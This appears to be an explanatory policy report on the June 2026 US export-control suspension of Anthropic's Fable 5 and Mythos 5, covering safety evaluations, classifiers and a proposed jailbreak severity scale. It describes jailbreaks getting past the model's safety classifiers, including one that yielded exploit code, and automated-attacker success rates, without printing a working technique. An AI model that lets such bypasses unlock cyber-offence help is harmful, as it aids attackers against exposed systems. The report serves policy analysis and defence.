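# Who decides that an AI model is too sensitive to release: government override of developers' safety evaluations

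## How developers rate their models and where governments came in

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and rate the risk. They decide whether to sell a model, to whom and with what protections based partly on that rating. In the United States, government scientists have tested such models before release under agreements dating from 2024, but only with the companies' consent and without the power to stop a release.

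An override is a government act that replaces a developer's own decision about a model's risk, release, safeguards or customers. It can tighten restrictions, as when officials force a model off the market that its developer considers safe enough to sell, or loosen them, as when officials insist on using a model for work its developer has ruled out. In June 2026 the US government for the first time overrode a developer's decision on a model already on public sale. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how an export control directive led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all its customers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When a developer and a government disagree about a model, whose assessment counts, and on what authority?

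### From a test result to a release decision

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. These models are hard to rate largely because they are general-purpose. The same skill in reading code that lets a model repair a program also lets it find flaws an intruder could use, and the developer may not know how strong that skill is until it tests the model.

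Safety evaluations measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In a capability test, evaluators give the model a task that would be useful to an attacker, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets and how often. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get the model to behave in forbidden ways. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a public summary of its safety practices, also lists threat modelling, in which the company works with outside experts to identify who might misuse a model and how. Anthropic has also submitted models to outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, an independent evaluation group.

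Test scores alone can't establish whether a model is safe to release. A laboratory test of cyberattacks can overstate the danger because real networks may have alert defenders, or understate it because other users may prompt the model better than the testers did. Someone has to judge how much danger a given score indicates. Developers have tried to settle part of that judgement in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which define the capabilities that count as dangerous and the safeguards required at each level.

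Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed on the outline of such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, sets out the procedure:

1. The company sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless something reduced it.
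2. It tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close the model is if it has not.
3. It names the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security for its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model.
4. It goes on developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

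The company makes the judgement at every one of these steps, including the last.

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue ends their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI itself. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which it wrote to comply with regulation, including the California law SB 53. Other developers categorise risks differently. OpenAI, for instance, assigns its models levels such as "High" and "Critical". A company risk rating is the level that a developer assigns to its own model under its own rules, whatever scale it uses.

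Both the test results and the release decision were public for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. Anthropic found that the model could identify and exploit software vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute then found in its own tests that Mythos could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, according to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The same attack would take humans about 20 hours. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to a set of launch partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. The federal government received access after negotiations with the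 White House. Organisations that may use a model before the general public can, or when the general public cannot, are called trusted partners.

Some observers dismissed the restricted release as publicity. Ball and Frazier reply that third-party testing validated Anthropic's findings. This is a good answer to doubts about the model's capability, but it doesn't settle how the company should respond to that capability. A company could accept the British result and still prefer a general release with stronger filters, a longer list of partners, or no release at all. Ball and Frazier also note that OpenAI soon developed a model with similar cyber abilities, so one company's caution could give defenders only limited time.

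### Classifiers and jailbreaks

Most release decisions fall between selling a model without restrictions and withholding it, and safeguards make these intermediate options possible. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Many also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because the classifier is separate, the developer can make it stricter or more lenient without retraining the main model.

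A stricter classifier blocks more attackers but also more honest users. This trade-off is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders may type the same request. Anthropic restricts both ransomware development, which has little or no defensive use, and vulnerability discovery, which defenders do every day. Security professionals can therefore apply to its Cyber Verification Program to use some models for work that the safeguards would otherwise restrict.

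A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, which other products may allow anyway, while a universal one gets past the safeguards on a whole class of behaviours. Developers expect people to find weaknesses. Anthropic, for example, runs bug bounty programmes that reward outside researchers for reporting flaws, and one of these programmes covers its classifiers. But developers and governments have not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a product should come off the market. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Hendrix, Anthropic disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was reason enough to recall Fable 5.

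### What "sensitive" can mean

People who call a model too sensitive to release may be talking about a company's opinion, an official label or a legal prohibition.

A company's risk rating is its own opinion of its model, and the company also chooses what consequences follow from the rating. Outsiders can compare the rating with the company's published framework and complain if the two do not match, but it is less clear how far anyone can hold the company to that framework.

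Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, US officials can designate a model a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Because outsiders do not know the threshold, they cannot check a designation the way they can check a company's rating. The order's oversight scheme is voluntary, so the designation alone does not take a model off sale.

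An export control legally prohibits sending goods or technology abroad, or giving foreign nationals access to them, without a licence. The Commerce Department can impose one privately through an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that a given export now needs a licence. The control applies regardless of how the company has rated its product.

A model can be sensitive in only one of these ways. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos Preview from the public in early May 2026, before the executive order. Fable 5 was on general sale with Anthropic's approval when the export control directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

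### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Governments first entered this process by asking developers for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. According to the text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies promised to test their systems before release, internally and with outside help, for dangers that included biological and cyber risks. They also promised to share information on managing those risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as a bridge to government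 action.

The action was an executive order later that year. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, to require testing of AI models, and the Commerce Department was to collect the results of developers' red teaming. This was the closest the federal government came to compelling developers before 2026, though it required them only to report, not to wait for permission. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

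In Seoul the companies made more detailed promises and gave governments a modest role. They agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where each is headquartered, "as appropriate". They also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate, and to share with their home governments some details too sensitive to publish. They promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company that gave its government no role could keep this promise by saying so. The companies could change their approach as the science developed if they gave their reasons publicly.

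### The testing agreements

Testing by government scientists began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was to receive major new models before and after their public release, study with the companies how to evaluate them, and work with its British counterpart to offer feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

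The institute continued under the new administration as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Announcing the change on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed under the guise of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards and work with other parts of the department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

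On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda.

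Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for learning the full extent of a capability, but the results don't describe the product on sale. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge it together with its classifiers and its list of customers. Government testers may therefore reasonably report that a model is dangerous while its developer reasonably concludes that the product is not. Their disagreement then depends on how much one trusts the safeguards.

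The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, without an immediate explanation, according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The reported order was an early sign of a struggle over who in government should judge AI models. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

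### Access without a veto

In 2024 NIST promised companies feedback, and in 2026 it spoke of information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Nothing it announced in either year gave government testers the power to delay or forbid a release.

Stronger measures were under discussion by then. Axios noted that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. On the day of the agreements, Ball and Frazier argued that the president probably lacked the authority to require such vetting. They proposed that developers volunteer their models for testing two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could use that time to help hospitals, local governments and other exposed organizations prepare. Developers would still decide whether to release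 their models.

A company makes its own decision when CAISI's feedback persuades it to strengthen a safeguard, or when it agrees in negotiation to give the government access, so neither is an override. It is less clear whether a company has been overridden when it gives way because it expects an order if it refuses, since outsiders may not be able to tell a reluctant concession from a willing one. Under the testing agreements, a developer could release a model even if CAISI's scientists thought it too dangerous, and the government would need a power outside the agreement to stop the release.

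## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two products that use the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. It put Fable 5 on general sale with safety classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

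In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in the spring. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing the work to that model. Anthropic's case for selling Fable 5 to everyone therefore depended on its safeguards, without which the public would have had Mythos 5.

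### Testing before the launch

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release and found no universal jailbreak. SC Media reported more detailed figures from Anthropic's launch documents. In a public bug bounty, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, both specific to one task. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that attempted offensive tasks over 400 turns of conversation and could backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. These attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

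All of these numbers come from Anthropic. They support its claim that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than a model it already sold. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, because the model behind Fable 5's classifiers was more capable than the one already on sale. Anthropic added that the automated tasks were mostly simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

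*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports a less reassuring result from the same launch documents. The UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic therefore knew when it released the model that skilled attackers had made progress quickly. The result is consistent with Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, since a technique can work over a long task and still unlock only a few behaviours.

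Anthropic had said at launch that people would find jailbreaks, probably including a universal one eventually. It planned to keep them narrow or hard to produce, and to watch for misuse and shut it down. For this purpose, it began storing Fable customers' data for 30 days, which customers disliked. So the company had planned for something like the narrow jailbreak that came to light within two days of the launch.

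Accounts differ on what the government had accepted. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected. A Reuters report, carried as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to Anthropic who claimed that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. But an early account, Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, relays a report that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch.

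These accounts could all be true if different agencies took different positions. The testing agreements gave no agency a formal power of approval, so any assurance Anthropic received from part of the government can only have been informal. Both claims that officials had no objection come from Anthropic's side.

### From Amazon's researchers to the White House

Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon had an unusual number of interests in the matter. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was one of the first Glasswing partners, and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

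On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call with White House officials on an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also told him he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

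In this version, from sources familiar with Amazon, the warning reached the government almost by accident, but other reports suggest it was more deliberate. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies contacted senior officials between that evening and Friday morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions.

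If officials asked for the feedback, Amazon was in effect doing a government evaluation, but without the published methods or neutrality that people might expect from a government laboratory. If they did not, the administration acted within a day on a warning from a company with its own commercial interests. The Decoder reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross responded to the companies' calls by gathering top White House officials for a meeting.

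### The directive of 12 June

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. On Axios's timing, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the written order arrived. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the order, but Herrera and Nolan also place them before it.

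In calls with senior officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and that other models could do the same things. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Nolan's summary of Politico's reporting. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Officials called the export controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order.

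Anthropic probably could not have fixed the bypass that afternoon. It announced a fix eighteen days later, which required training a new classifier. Amodei could have paused Fable 5 at once while his staff and the government's examined the evidence together. That would have meant accepting that a warning without published evidence was enough to take a product with a very large number of users off sale. Whether his refusal was reasonable depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and the government never published an assessment of that.

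Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, a copy of which Reuters saw, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required the company to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied on a 2018 export control law, and one expert told Reuters that the department had never used the law this way before.

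Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. This is compatible with what Reuters saw, since Lutnick identified the kind of user he feared but apparently not the technical finding that made such use more likely. Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the evidence for this suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. Without more evidence, Semafor's report adds little to the case for the order.

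### Why a ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown

The directive did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut off all customers from both models by about 10 pm that night. Its other models stayed available.

The rule on "deemed exports" treats access by a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a German engineer in California as well as a customer in Berlin. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship. An online service can estimate a user's location from an internet address or a payment card, but neither establishes citizenship. The company said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately.

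Mythos 5's users belonged to a small number of organisations that Anthropic already knew, so the company could in principle have asked those organisations to exclude their foreign employees. But it had no time to arrange this on a Friday evening under threat of prosecution.

According to Anthropic, officials demanded at 1 pm that it take both models down, and the directive produced that result within hours. The directive's wording was narrower than the demand, and Anthropic chose to comply with a total shutdown, so an observer could argue that the government did not order one. But officials must have had some idea that a consumer AI service does not record its users' nationality.

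### From the impasse to the return on 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Also on 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

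That view has some mathematical support. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, a scientist at NIST, which is part of Lutnick's department, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof shows only that some successful prompt exists, not how hard it is to find or how much damage it could do, so it counts against demanding perfect safeguards but not better ones. By 18 June Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a way to judge the danger of future jailbreaks, which suggests that officials had begun to move away from demanding perfect safeguards.

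Lutnick first eased the suspension on Friday 26 June, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, or to their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list at any time and reimpose the licence requirement, according to The State of AI. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

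Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off sale. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* noted that the letter did not mention Fable. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a classifier.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments about future cooperation. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

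Accounts of the suspension give its length as 18 or 19 days, depending on what they measure. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, the count used in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Customers waited 19 days, from the shutdown on 12 June to the return on 1 July. For the organisations that Lutnick approved on 26 June, the ban on Mythos 5 lasted 14 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the shutdown.

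Axios wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Anthropic announced no nationality check, and Fable 5 went back on sale globally. This is easier to explain if the government objected to what a foreign user could do after a jailbreak. If it had objected to foreigners using the model at all, it would have retreated completely. On the first explanation, officials banned foreign nationals because that was the legal tool available to them, and the real negotiation was about the classifier.

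### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has not published its report, so outsiders know it mostly through Anthropic and one reviewer to whom Anthropic showed it. Anthropic's description also changed. On 12 June the company said the technique had identified a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after Anthropic had spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, says that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, also produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company's first statement did not mention this exploit code, which is the more serious finding.

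Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. For the vulnerabilities, it reported that many could, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. For the exploit, it tested eight models: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. All eight produced the same demonstration. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the task did not need a model anywhere close to Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to a Mythos-class model and involved only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution.

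The comparison is good evidence about the outputs in the report. If Anthropic's results are accurate, someone who wanted those outputs did not need Fable 5, and banning foreigners from Fable 5 could not stop a Chinese user from getting them from a Chinese model. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, because researchers who want to show that a bypass works may well try it on an easy target. Finding out whether the bypass was dangerous would require using it on harder targets, where Mythos 5 can succeed and the eight other models can't, and seeing whether the classifiers still failed to respond. Anthropic said that no such failure had happened, but it did not publish a test of this that others could check.

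Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders ask, and an AI model has to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. She is an experienced outsider, though Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. The open letter's 80 or more signatories lend weight to its position on policy, but they did not publish a reproduction of the Amazon tests. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also judged the reported capabilities unremarkable, based partly on Anthropic's comparison.

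Government officials maintained throughout that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but they published no tests. Their fullest explanation came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official said that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first.

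Anthropic compared Fable 5's outputs with those of other models, whereas the official compared the models themselves and treated any hole in Fable 5's safeguards as a sign that the next one might expose Mythos 5's abilities. CyberScoop describes similar reasoning, saying the Amazon report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were close. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, because nobody fears the abilities that Haiku's safeguards restrict.

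The official's view also explains why GPT-5.5 was treated differently, which otherwise looks arbitrary. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, yet the model was still on sale in June without any export control. A universal jailbreak of a weaker model may well matter less than a narrow one of a much stronger model. But the government needed to show that this was true here, and it argued from a small failure to a large one without evidence for the steps between. CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested on the day that Mythos 5 returned. The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but neither side has settled what else their technique could have obtained.

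### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. By its own figures, the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the few that remain the model may give information that is too thin to help an attacker. (CyberScoop gives 99.9%, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%".)

The 99% blocking rate covers the one technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence about others. An attacker who learns that a technique no longer works will vary it. As broader evidence, Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion would be valuable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, but Anthropic reported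 it second-hand and without data. Resilient Cyber treats CAISI as having verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic did not claim. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department has an awkward question to answer, because that view also covers the safeguards that were in place on 12 June.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This buffer, which it calls a safety margin, is meant to limit a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier to material Anthropic had blocked only out of caution. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it said the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average, as Help Net Security's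 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are affected most. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan a holiday will rarely trigger the cyber classifier, while a programmer or a security analyst may trigger it every day. The Resilient Cyber article describes a first-hand case in which Opus 4.8 answered a request made to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks. By September, Anthropic had reported in its documentation for the successor model, Fable 5.1, that false alarms were less frequent than at Fable 5's launch, though still more frequent than with Opus 5.

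For the behaviour that Amazon reported, the new classifier may do little more than change which Anthropic model answers. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The classifier can still be worth having if it also catches harder requests of the same kind that Opus 4.8 could not handle as well. But then the bypass mattered because of what it might have led to, which is closer to the government's position than to Anthropic's.

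### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Both sides had argued about whether a jailbreak was serious without agreeing on what "serious" meant. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

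A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the grader judges | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
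| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | The technique is already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get an initial level. But if the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

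A grader may raise the initial level but not lower it, so a company cannot argue a bad score down after it has been calculated. The grader may raise the level when the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging component. The example assumes that a jailbroken model found the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because an attacker could have entered countless systems through a flaw that nobody knew how to look for. If the jailbreak worked only on that flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But the grader could correct for this, because a new, hard-to-find, critical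 flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for raising a level.

Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell again. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing, the first axis scores zero, and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both years, but the rating dropped because other security tools have improved.

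Anthropic's figures indicate that eight weaker models can produce the exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability, and the Amazon finding, which led to an 18-day export control, would presumably also rate as informational.

### Is comparison with existing tools the right test for a state?

Recalling one product is hard to justify without such a comparison. Withdrawing Fable 5 protects people only from attacks that Fable 5 makes possible. If attackers can quickly switch to another model, a recall doesn't stop them, and it deprives defenders of a tool. Danny Jenkins, the chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that same week. His account suggests that models still on the market posed considerable danger after the ban on Fable 5.

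A state, however, has to consider more than product recalls. If several models on sale can already find a flaw in hospital software that no hospital has repaired, another model that finds it gives attackers almost nothing new. The scale would correctly give a score close to zero, yet the hospitals would still be in danger. In the Log4Shell example, the score falls to zero when defenders also know about the flaw and can scan for it, so the danger is lower too. But attackers' tools can improve faster than hospitals repair their systems. Officials could then conclude from a score of zero that this jailbreak isn't the problem, but not that the hospitals are safe.

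The baseline also rises with each release. Each developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that its competitors' models already do what its own jailbroken model does, even as the capabilities available to any attacker grow year by year. A government that judged each model only against the others would never have a point at which to object. The official who told Axios about a bar set by Mythos was trying to establish one, at a level of capability that nobody had yet put on general sale.

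Such a bar would amount to a ban on the public release of models above it if any jailbreak justified a recall, because every known safeguard has some weakness. Anthropic made this objection on 12 June, when it warned that the standard would halt new releases across the industry. The government itself did not apply so strict a rule. It let Fable 5 return with a classifier that nearly always stops one technique, with no assurance that others would not be found.

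A state mainly needs someone to make the comparison for the technique and its variations, not only for the examples in a report. CNAS proposes a process for this, in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and variants of it, test them on models from across the industry, and rate the result. Their rating would also have four axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain the method. Under the third, material already available elsewhere counts as less severe. CNAS therefore keeps Anthropic's comparison as one consideration, but not a decisive one, and puts government testers in charge.

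The level should then guide the response, which might be a patch, broader repairs to the safeguards, access only for users who prove their identity, or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. A process like this might have led to a different decision on 12 June, or to the same decision with reasons given. But reproducing an attack and its variants takes time, and officials who believe a hostile state is already using a jailbreak may feel they cannot wait for the results. A temporary pause during testing could address this, and is roughly what the government says it asked for.

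### A scale drafted by the companies it grades

An obvious complaint about the CJS scale is that the AI developers who own and maintain it have an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber says this raises the same doubts as software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. It would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with NIST and the NSA, so moving the work to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

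The draft contains some protection against self-serving grades. Its criteria are public, so others can apply them to the same jailbreak and compare results, and the floor prevents anyone from using discretion to lower a score. But the floor protects only the result of the formula. A company that wanted a lenient grade would seek it in the capability gain score, where a single zero ends the grading and the standard of comparison includes products that the drafting companies have released. The developer of the jailbroken model will often be best placed to run that comparison, as Anthropic did in June, but it will also have the most to gain from a zero.

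The software industry's experience suggests that people may also rely on severity scores without considering the circumstances. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies used it to set repair deadlines. According to Resilient Cyber, the federal cybersecurity agency has now replaced those rules with a method that considers circumstances, because a CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Jailbreaks raise the same issue because one that works on a shop's customer service chatbot also works on an agent that can change a power company's systems, with very different consequences.

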